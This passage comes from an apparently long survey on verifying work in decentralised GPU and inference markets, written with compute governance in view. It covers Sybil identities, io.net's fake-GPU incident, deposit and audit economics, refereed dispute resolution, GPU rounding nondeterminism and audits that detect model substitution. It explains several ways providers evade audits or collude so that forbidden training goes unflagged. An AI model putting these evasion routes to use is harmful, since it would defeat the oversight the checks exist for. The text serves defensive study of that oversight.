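The methods reveal almost nothing about completeness. BOINC runs in the background at low priority, so other work on the same machine is normal. Volunteers can also divide a machine between several projects. Statistics sites add up each machine's credit across BOINC projects, which is a little like the compute accounting proposed for data centres. But credit covers only the work a machine did for those projects, and such accounting also needs the machine's total capacity.

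The sites can also combine a volunteer's accounts on different projects, but only if the volunteer registered them all with the same email address.

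## Deposits and disposable identities in paid markets

Volunteers who falsified results for SETI@home gained a higher place in a ranking, whereas providers who cheat in a paid market gain money. Lin and Zhang list three ways a provider can save on computing and still collect the full price: running a smaller model than the customer ordered, cutting the computation short, and making up the output. Some networks also reward owners for keeping hardware available, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what they have. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect some providers to misreport their location as well. The metering system they are designing for a network called D-PIN would check providers often enough that overstating hardware loses money on average.

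### Names that cost nothing

A banned provider can return under a new key, just as a barred volunteer could open a new account. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains that this is hard to prevent because remote observers can see only the identities presented to a network, not the people and machines behind them. A customer who compares answers from three providers may therefore be comparing three answers from the same machine.

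Without an authority to vouch for them, two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of bandwidth, storage and computing power, and shows that someone with, for example, forty times the resources of the weakest machine that can pass could pose as forty machines. The gap may well be that wide on a GPU market. io.net, a network that rents out independent owners' GPUs, multiplies rewards by 10 for an H100 data-centre card and by 0.25 for a consumer RTX 4070, a fortyfold difference, according to its page *IO Staking*.

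Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise one machine can pass under an unlimited number of names by reusing the same resources for each. Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can hand over random data and keep asking for pieces of it, but that data fills the space the machine was supposed to offer. Letting established members vouch for newcomers does not help either, because a large enough group of cheats can vouch for any number of invented names.

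Douceur concludes that a large network cannot reliably tell its members apart without a central authority, although the authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a network that identifies machines by internet address relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and one that uses keys built into the hardware relies on the manufacturer.

### Fake GPUs on io.net

In April 2024, io.net was about to launch its own coin, and owners hoped to receive some for connecting their GPUs. Critics doubted that the network had as many GPUs as it displayed. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, replied that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

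The attack showed that a device can report itself as a GPU without being one. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, sellers were offering virtual GPUs, and a leak of user IDs let people make non-existent machines appear in io.net's public listing. Recent reports had put the network at over half a million machines. io.net's tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" ones, but people had gamed the tests too, and Shadid settled on about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and suitable for clusters. Some of the other 108,000 may have been real GPUs that were inactive or unsuitable for clusters.

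io.net spent several days blocking fake devices. The supply of real ones also fell for a while, until their owners reconnected, and the company announced a second rewards programme for May. The episode is a warning about compute accounting: the public figure for the network's capacity was about forty times too high, even though io.net had a better view of its own network than any overseer would.

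io.net's documentation now describes an hourly test. Each device searches for a number that fits a required pattern, and the system checks that the device has as much memory as its owner claims (*Proof of Work* is the name of both the method and the page). The test can load a device for up to 15 minutes. A device that fails may lose rewards and become unavailable for hire. One common cause of failure is that the card is busy with other work, so the test is also a rough check for side jobs. It reveals nothing about the rest of the hour, or about what a customer does with the card after hiring it.

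### Deposits and withheld earnings

io.net also asks for a deposit. Owners lock up at least 200 of the network's coins per card, and more for powerful cards, so a machine with eight H100s needs 16,000. Withdrawing the coins takes 14 days. If io.net concludes that an owner has faked hardware, compromised data or provided poor service, it can confiscate part of the deposit, a penalty called slashing. The owner has a month to appeal. At the minimum rate, 1.8 million fake cards would need deposits of 360 million coins.

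Deposits also keep out honest owners who have no money to spare. Lin and Zhang therefore use the provider's own earnings as the stake. Their market holds each payment for a number of days, and a provider that it catches cheating loses everything it has not yet received. Cheating does not pay if, for every job:

*p* × *d* × (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*

Here *p* is the probability that the market audits the job, *d* is the probability that an audit exposes cheating, *B* is any deposit, *E* is the provider's unpaid earnings and *g* is what the provider gains by cheating on that job. When the condition holds, each dishonest job at best breaks even on average, and so does any combination of them. This remains true if the provider starts again under a new name, because the condition also covers jobs done under that name.

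Lin and Zhang argue that the gain from cheating is always less than the price of the job. Cheating saves at most the cost of the computing, which is less than the price if honest work is profitable. To be safe, they set the gain equal to the full price.

Suppose a provider serves 2,000 equally priced jobs a day, the market holds payments for seven days, and an audit detects a dishonest job 90% of the time. After the first week, the market holds the provider's pay for 14,000 jobs. Auditing one job in 12,600 is then just enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Lin and Zhang double the rate as a safety margin, which gives 0.32 audits a day, or about one every three days. A busier provider has more pay at risk, so the market can audit a smaller share of its jobs, and the daily number of audits stays the same.

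| Jobs per day | Pay held, in jobs | Share of jobs audited | Audits per day | Audits of a new name before its held pay reaches the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 1 in 630 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 0.32 | 21 |
| 20,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 0.32 | 26 |

A provider has no earnings to lose under a new name, so the market always audits that name's first job and then audits less often as its earnings build up. It also requires a deposit of about a ninth of the first job's price, in case the audit misses something. Splitting work among names is unattractive under these rules because a provider with 2,000 jobs a day faces ten times as many audits if it divides them equally among ten names as it would under one.

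This system deters cheating without catching much of it. With the same figures, a provider that cheated on every job for a day would have a 75% chance of avoiding detection. It would still lose on average, because the average gain would be worth about 1,740 jobs and the average loss about 3,480.

The calculation assumes that providers can spend what they earn, that verdicts arrive before the money goes out, that the settler enforces forfeits and that auditors don't collude with providers. On BeeNet, the live network that Lin and Zhang describe, the operator runs the audits, so everyone else has to trust it to enforce forfeits and not to collude with providers.

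#### Wrongful forfeits

An audit can also flag an honest job by mistake, which costs the provider a week's pay. Lin and Zhang show that a market can deter cheats without driving away honest providers only if:

*f* / *d* ≤ *ε* / *γ*

where *f* is the probability that an audit flags an honest job, *d* is again the detection rate, *ε* is the share of income that honest providers will tolerate losing to mistakes and *γ* is the gain from cheating as a share of the job's price. If providers will tolerate losing 1%, audits detect 90% of cheating and the gain equals the full price, *f* can be at most 0.9%. At 1%, no audit rate works. Holding payments for longer doesn't help, because it raises the cost of a mistaken forfeit as much as that of a deserved one. The 0.9% limit also leaves no room for the safety margin. Doubling the audit rate lowers it to 0.45%.

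Auditors may struggle to be this accurate, because honest runs on different hardware can produce different text. In Lin and Zhang's test of BeeNet, 16 of the requests used settings that remove deliberate randomness, and each model's answers matched word for word. They point out that this sample, all from one class of hardware, is too small to estimate an error rate.

#### Partial penalties

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that taking only part of a deposit weakens the deterrent. If each offence costs 20% of the remaining deposit, about a third is left after five offences. The sixth penalty is then much smaller than the first, but the provider still saves the same amount by cheating, so a deposit just large enough to deter the first offence is too small to deter later ones.

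Shang and colleagues modelled three inference networks that combine deposits with random re-execution of jobs. All three pass the usual test, which considers one job in isolation. But over many jobs, a provider can earn more by cheating than by honest work: 5.4% to 8.2% more on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn. Expelling providers whose deposits have shrunk too far makes almost no difference, because a provider must be caught many times before its deposit falls that low.

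Confiscating the whole deposit solves the problem in this model. Lin and Zhang's market does this, although they say a full analysis of repeated cheating in their scheme is still missing. io.net's rules provide for taking "a portion" of the deposit.

How a network divides penalties between identities also affects its resistance to Sybil attacks. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) examines deposits that back several services at once and proves that one slashing rule resists one type of Sybil attack but not another.

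### Paying only for accepted answers

A cheat who wants payment also wants the customer to accept the answer. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) builds a method on this incentive. A customer sends the same calculation to several providers, most of whom may be dishonest. Even honest answers differ slightly because of rounding and approximation, so the customer announces in advance how far apart the answers may be. If the highest and lowest are within that limit, the customer accepts and uses their midpoint. The cheats know the limit and choose answers that do as much damage as possible without too much risk of rejection.

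A looser limit is sometimes better for the customer than the strictest one. One of the paper's examples has a single honest provider, whose answer is off by at most 1, so two honest answers could never be more than 2 apart. If the customer sets the limit at 2 and the cheats respond in the way that is best for them, the customer accepts an answer only 37% of the time, with an average squared error of 2.1. Raising the limit to 6.75 increases the acceptance rate to 81% and the average squared error to 10.1, or a typical error of about 3. The customer in this example prefers the higher limit because getting an answer matters a lot to them. In another example, the two sides' goals differ so much that the customer never accepts anything.

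Extra identities don't help cheats, because only the highest and lowest answers count. If a cheat supplied both, the honest answer would lie between them and the midpoint would move towards the truth. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues avoid the problem that Douceur described without identifying anyone. But they need at least one honest provider, a numerical answer and a customer who can tolerate some error. Lin and Zhang's audits are better suited to text, and with them most jobs run only once.

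### Tying a name to a graphics card

Some networks try to ensure that each name has a physical GPU behind it. Chutes, which runs AI models on anonymous providers' machines, describes a timed test in which the GPU performs a series of matrix multiplications. Its speed and memory show whether it is as powerful as the provider claims. Chutes also derives an encryption key from the GPU's identifier and a random challenge, and removes providers who fail a check. Chutes reports in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that it has moved its whole platform to trusted hardware.

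A speed test can distinguish a strong card from a weak one, but it does not identify the card. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) use small rounding differences between GPU designs to identify a card's model, though not the individual unit. They acknowledge that a provider could pass the work to an identical card elsewhere, and they describe their measurements as heuristic indicators. One of their tests, which resembles Douceur's storage challenge, places random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that takes noticeably longer if the data is gone.

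*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes an attempt to recognise the individual chip. A GPU contains many small processors, and the time each one takes to reach memory depends on its position on the chip. A customer with no special access can run a program that measures these times and turns them into a map. On an RTX 5090 at full load, the map barely changed over six hours.

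The program also told the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell one RTX 5090 from another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that. Their evidence is stronger for recognising types of hardware. Memory timings clearly separated three generations of data-centre GPU, so a provider would find it hard to pass off an old V100 as a B200.

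Alpay and Alpay also checked where the machines were. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. Using timings from 168 measuring points, they placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 other locations they tried. For a V100, which had fewer measuring points nearby, the bound was 270 kilometres. Another run, which sent signals outwards from the rented machine, was much less precise. It ruled out nine of 11 locations and left Reykjavik as plausible as the claimed site in Sofia.

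A provider can refuse the test or delay its replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a machine is far away. The provider could also have a machine elsewhere reply for it. Alpay and Alpay argue that the map of the chip would expose the substitute, but this depends on telling apart chips of the same model, which they did not test. They don't consider the certificate tamper-proof, and recommend it for cooperative hosts.

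A reliable fingerprint would help an overseer notice when one card is working under two keys or in two markets, and so count capacity correctly. But someone would have to measure every card first, and a card that never joins a market would go uncounted. The fingerprint also would not identify the card's owner.

### Deposits in the hands of an overseer

Suppose a customer orders text from a banned model and the provider delivers it. If Lin and Zhang's market selects the job for an audit, the auditor reruns the banned model and finds that the outputs match, so the provider gets paid. The penalties are for departing from the order, which this provider followed. Forbidden workloads don't appear on io.net's list of offences either. In the model of Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, a provider who performed the forbidden calculation accurately would count as "honest".

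These calculations don't fit an overseer's problem either. Lin and Zhang count only saved computing as a gain, and they concede that the gain could exceed the job's price if a provider profits in another way, such as by reselling prompts. Customers who can't get a banned model elsewhere might also pay well above the usual price. If breaking the rules were worth 100 times the price of an ordinary job, the same formulas would require 32 audits a day instead of 0.32, and a false-flag rate of at most 0.009%.

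The stake can also be tiny. At BeeNet's published prices, a card that produces 400 tokens a second around the clock earns about $14 in seven days. Losing that much may well deter an owner from skimping on electricity, but it would not deter anyone with a serious reason to train or serve a banned model.

A market could change its rules so that providers agree to forfeit a much larger deposit if they run a restricted workload, and so that a good reputation depends on compliance as well as accuracy. This is a reasonable proposal because a deposit is one of the few things that anyone can take from an anonymous provider.

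To enforce such a rule, someone would have to show the settler which model ran and that the rule forbade it. This is most feasible where the customer buys answers from a named model, because an auditor could check the model's hash against an approved list and repeat the job to confirm that the provider used that model. The auditor would have to make very few mistakes, for the same reason as before, and examine far more jobs. If it audited one job in 6,300, it would almost certainly miss a single forbidden job, and single jobs may matter to an overseer even though they don't matter to a market.

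For a training run, the settler might need evidence about work done under many keys. A whole-machine rental has no agreed result to reproduce, so the evidence would have to come from the machine itself or from somebody who had seen the job.

Even with good evidence, the overseer needs a settler willing to act on it. Customers and providers who dislike the rule can move to a market that doesn't have it, and an owner who uses a card for forbidden work outside any market has no deposit to lose. Providers inside the market will dispute a large forfeit, so the settler also needs a way to decide who is right, preferably without rerunning the whole job.

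## Settling disputes by recomputing one step

Refereed delegation lets a much weaker machine settle a dispute over a forfeit than rerunning the whole job would, which needs hardware that could have done the job in the first place. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a customer who gives the same job to several servers and is sure to get the right answer if at least one of them is honest. Majority voting, as in BOINC, fails when most of the servers return the same wrong answer.

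A program runs as a long series of steps, each of which turns one state of the computer's memory into the next. If two servers start from the same state and finish with different results, there must be a first step where they diverge. Their states match before that step and differ after it, so at least one server is wrong. The referee can find out which by executing that one step.

To find the step where the two servers first diverge, the referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through the job. If the hashes match, the divergence is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. Each further question halves the remaining stretch, so 30 rounds are enough for a program of a billion steps. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

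### Disputes on a blockchain

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) independently arrived at much the same procedure in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. The computers that maintain a blockchain can agree on the result of a small calculation but not a large one, so they can settle a dispute if it is first reduced to a small calculation. In their system, TrueBit, a provider posts a result and a deposit on the Ethereum blockchain, and anyone who gets a different result can challenge it. The two sides then narrow the disagreement to a single step that Ethereum can check.

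This approach is called optimistic verification, because the network accepts a result unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI models. Its dispute procedure finds the disputed operation in the model and then the disputed processor instruction within that operation. It can handle a language model with 7 billion weights on an ordinary PC without a GPU. The challenge period typically lasts seven days, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), so most customers would use an answer long before it became final.

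Optimistic verification also needs somebody to check results that are nearly always right. Suppose a check costs $1 and catching a cheat earns the checker $1,000. If providers cheat on fewer than one job in a thousand, checking loses money, so nobody does it and cheating becomes safe. This is called the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to rely on one honest volunteer to check everything. TrueBit therefore requires providers to post a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to whoever spots it. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay between 5 and 50 times the cost of the task to fund the checking.

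Conway and colleagues' system instead fines inattentive checkers. For each job, it selects some checkers who must respond, but a checker has to compute the result to find out whether it was selected. In their example, this costs $0.002 per request, on top of $0.001 for the computation itself. Because checkers must rerun every job, the system also loses much of the saving from trusting results by default.

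If each of ten checkers independently has a 50% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%. If one person runs all ten under different names, that chance falls to 50%.

### How Verde handles a training run

A training run is too large for the original procedure because its state is many gigabytes of weights and each step involves billions of operations on a GPU. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Gensyn, adapts refereed delegation to find the disputed training step and then the disputed operation within it.

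Suppose two providers train the same model for 8,000 steps and report different final weights. During training, each saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Both send the referee hashes of these checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers go back to the last checkpoint they agree on, rerun the next 400 steps and produce a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 disputed steps and hash each one to find the step where they diverged.

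With 20 checkpoints at each level, a provider never has to repeat more than 6% of the training run. In this example it repeats 420 steps, or 5.25%. With 100 checkpoints, the maximum falls to under 1.1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. These storage figures count only the weights. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps extra data twice as large as the weights, so saving everything needed to resume training would take about three times as much space, which is a lot for someone with one graphics card at home.

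The providers then run the disputed step once more. This time they record every operation in it as an entry in a graph, including the operations that measure the error and update the weights. Each entry names the operation, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee finds the first entry on which the two providers differ and looks at what the difference is:

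- If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the customer's description of the model.
- If they disagree about the input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint or earlier operation that it came from, on which both providers had already agreed.
- If they agree on everything except the output, the referee recomputes the operation.

Neither provider can change its claimed results between the two searches, because the checkpoint hashes from the first search are computed from the same graph entries. Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues estimate that even the largest operation in most language models can be divided into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

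At least two providers run every job, so the total computation at least doubles. Arun and colleagues expect it to stay below ten times that of the job alone, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. They have not yet adapted the referee to run on a blockchain. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Verde as unsuitable for direct use there because the referee must hold the whole program and perform large matrix multiplications.

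### Why honest machines disagree

All of this assumes that two honest providers get identical results, which is often false on GPUs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

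The bracket in the second line should equal −65,503. The format's values are 32 apart at this size, so the computer rounds the result to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, and different GPUs divide it differently, so their results can differ by tiny rounding errors. These differences can grow during training because each step uses the result of the previous one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

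Hashes make this worse because a difference in the last digit of one number changes them. A referee who expected exact matches would accuse an honest provider of cheating. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025), a paper from the compute network Lilypad, concludes that exact recomputation can't work across different GPUs. Two lines of research suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic.

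### Fixing the order of operations

RepOps, a software library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde, makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. When a GPU multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), each entry in the result is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order, but fixes the order in which it adds the products within each entry.

This leaves some of the GPU's processors idle. Arun and colleagues' introduction puts the extra time for large matrix multiplications below 30%, but their own measurements are higher, at about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. For whole models, the extra time varies widely:

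| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The roughly 60% overhead that Arun and colleagues highlight is therefore the best case, for a small model on a data-centre card. On the T4, an older and cheaper card, training the same model takes almost five times as long as usual. Providers incur this overhead on every job, whether or not anyone disputes the result.

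The tests also used only 32-bit numbers and one Nvidia GPU at a time, but developers commonly train in lower precision and on many GPUs. Arun and colleagues leave multi-GPU training for future work, so RepOps could not yet settle a dispute within a joint run such as Covenant-72B, whose participants each needed about eight GPUs.

Srivastava and colleagues' method lets each GPU keep its own order of operations. The provider calculates in higher precision than the customer asked for and rounds each intermediate result. Where another GPU might round the other way, the provider records the direction it rounded, and an auditor rounds the same way. This produced identical weights on all three GPU types for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the GPT-2 log grew by about 20 megabytes per step. Arun and colleagues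 object that nothing guarantees the errors will stay small enough for rounding to remove them.

### Reproducing the hardware's rounding

Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, reproduces the provider's rounding errors afterwards on an ordinary processor and requires no change to the provider's software. Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in units called tensor cores, and Nvidia has only partly documented how these round, so Badash and colleagues feed them carefully chosen numbers and infer the method from the results. For example, the tensor cores in an A100 add the first eight products to a running total and then add the next eight, while those in the newer H100 add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit of precision.

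Badash and colleagues built simulators from these findings and tested them on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and every bit matched. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia GPU and several number formats, including lower-precision ones that RepOps does not yet support. Simulating one multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. That is too slow for rerunning a whole training job, but a referee who has narrowed a dispute to one operation has to simulate only that operation.

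Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model. Other researchers have covered more hardware. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers 11 Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 to the B200, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers AMD GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, predicted every bit of a complete forward pass of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, without using a GPU. Cankaya also compared repeated runs on rented GPUs. The results were identical whenever the GPU type, software, number format, division of the model among GPUs and number of requests processed together were the same, even on A100s from two different rental companies. The only exceptions were certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers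 in whatever order they arrive.

This contradicts Boniardi and colleagues, who hold that some randomness remains even when all these conditions are fixed. Cankaya's evidence is more convincing because it comes from direct comparisons and traces the exceptions to particular lines of code. But it covers only inference, and the person checking must know the provider's exact set-up, which on an anonymous network means relying on what the provider reports.

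#### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts any result that falls within a calculated margin of error for each operation. If a challenger finds a larger difference, the two sides narrow it down to one operation. A formula for the worst possible rounding error may resolve the dispute. If it doesn't, a small committee reruns the operation and votes. The system added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. Yao and colleagues also tried to alter results while staying within the margins. None of their attacks succeeded against margins based on measurements from real GPUs, but up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B against the looser theoretical margins.

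The committee needs an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption than one honest provider. Cankaya objects to any tolerance because a cheat can hide information or extra computation inside it. Proof-of-learning, an earlier method for checking training, also allows small differences, and other researchers have forged its records.

### Agreement on a forbidden job

A dispute begins only when two parties report different results. If every provider carries out a forbidden training run correctly, all the hashes match and nobody has grounds for a challenge. Adding another honest provider would only make the run more reliable. A customer who secretly owns all the providers can also make them agree on a false result, since Verde's guarantee requires at least one honest provider.

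Even when a dispute arises, the part the referee recomputes reveals little about the workload. It may be a single matrix multiplication, which looks much the same in a permitted model as in a forbidden one. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it a privacy advantage that only the disputed part of a computation becomes public.

Verde's referee does have more information than that, because it needs the model's structure, initial weights and training data to rule on some disputes. An overseer in this role could compare the initial weights with a list and estimate how much computing the run would take, but not how much had gone into producing the initial weights. However, the overseer would get all this from the customer's disclosure before any dispute began, and a customer with something to hide could choose a market that doesn't require disclosure. Srivastava and colleagues face a similar limit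 with commercial models, where only auditors whom the developer trusts with the weights can do the checking.

Once a job has been disclosed, recomputation could help confirm that it was the one that ran. Suppose a provider claims to have used a model on an approved list, and an auditor gets a different answer from that model. A referee could settle who is right with little computation, and a market would need such a ruling before confiscating a large deposit. But the auditor must still rerun the job to justify the accusation, and Yao and colleagues assume that challengers have about as much computing power as providers. For a long training run, the overseer would have to own about as much hardware as the provider used, or hire someone trustworthy who does.

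Cankaya's work offers a limited way to detect undeclared work. GPUs usually process several requests together, and adding a request can change the rounding errors in the others. If a provider declares four requests but secretly processes five, the mismatch may show up in the declared answers. It reveals the number of requests but not their content, and it isn't reliable. In Cankaya's tests, the effect disappeared when the model was processing inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some batch sizes gave identical results even with shorter inputs. Work that the machine does before or after the declared job doesn't affect the answers.

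## Checking which model produced an answer

A provider that sells answers can cut its costs by running a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a paper on such model substitution, gives the example of a provider that advertises the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights but runs the version with 70 billion. More subtly, a provider can quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. It can also substitute the model on only some requests, or run the real one whenever a request looks like a test.

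Exact recomputation could expose all of this, but the checker would need to know the provider's hardware and software in detail. Most published checks therefore allow small differences, and some need only the text a customer receives.

### Audits of paid services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, including in countries where those companies don't sell it. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers.) They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared.

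Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the service claimed to provide. In three more, it was the claimed model, but the match was unusually loose. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

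In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so cost-cutting doesn't explain every case. LLMmap may have misidentified some of these models, although it identified all eight models correctly when the team queried the official services.

The team measured error rates on six services it set up itself, three honest and three with known substitutions. LLMmap flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, model equality testing, tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. It flagged honest services 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

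A fingerprint match doesn't guarantee that users get the model's full performance. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google. Benchmark scores can also miss a substitution. One service appeared to be running Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini, and the two score within two percentage points of each other on a set of hard science questions. The gap was clear only on competition mathematics, where it was 11 points.

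#### Scoring answers with the model's own weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run it and calculate how likely it was to produce each answer. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this to catch providers that substitute on as few as one request in ten. They measure the surprise of a token as the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave it. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect, so each answer gets a score:

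*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Text from another model tends to contain tokens to which the advertised model assigns low probability, which gives it a high score. Honest providers also differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, while occasional substitution produces individual outliers. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. In one of their set-ups, the test flags a provider if more than seven of 200 answers score above 3.

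They tested this on 26 commercial offerings of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. This figure assumes the providers were honest, which they judged from the providers' documentation and a short test. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

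The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up the detection rate stayed at or below 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to customers' prompts, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Heavily quantised versions almost always passed the test when answers were short. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another text-only audit that responds to a change of model but hardly at all to an ordinary change of temperature.

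### Reading an answer is cheaper than writing it

A language model generates one token at a time, and the GPU must reload the model's weights for each one. Someone checking a finished answer can feed it in with the prompt and process every position in parallel. The arithmetic is the same, but the GPU finishes it much faster.

Three methods use this with some help from the provider. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the decentralised AI company Prime Intellect, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal state. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the provider's choice of each token with a trusted re-run. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the members of a network check one another.

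| Method | What the provider supplies | What the checker recomputes | Errors in the published tests | Hardware tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues | The answer and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The model's final internal state | None | A100, RTX 4090 |
| Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues | The answer, written with an agreed random seed | The choice of every token | Almost none for 4-bit quantisation after 300 tokens; some smaller changes missed | A100, H200 |
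| VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues | The answer, internal states and signed hashes of them | The internal states of one section of the model | 0.15% of cheating missed, 1.9% of honest work flagged | RTX 5090, A100, Mac M4 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% as much compute as inference, which looks optimistic. In their timings, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, checking took 33 milliseconds and inference took 1,278, a ratio of 2.6%. These are elapsed times with several machines checking in parallel, so the total compute used for checking is greater. The paper's formula for the 1% divides the prompt length by the combined length of prompt and answer, which gives 80% in this example. Karvonen and colleagues say that reading text is often three to five times faster than writing it, which would mean one check takes 20% to 33% as much compute as inference.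 Any of these figures would be practical for a market that audits one job in thousands, but the difference would matter to an overseer that wanted to check every answer.

#### Fingerprints of the internal state

As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Under TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding differences between GPUs mostly affect small activations, so the largest ones stay fairly stable. The provider stores these 128 activations as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficients take 258 bytes, while the full set of last-layer activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

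The checker runs the same model over the same text and compares the results. One test rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers it compares differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model.

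A valid fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that it generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and still pass. The provider would still have to run the promised model over the text once, which would reduce its savings. They leave this problem to future work, along with detecting slight fine-tuning, which barely changes the largest activations. Their preliminary tests could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit inference only by a small margin.

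Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. It can't show who wrote the text either.

#### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

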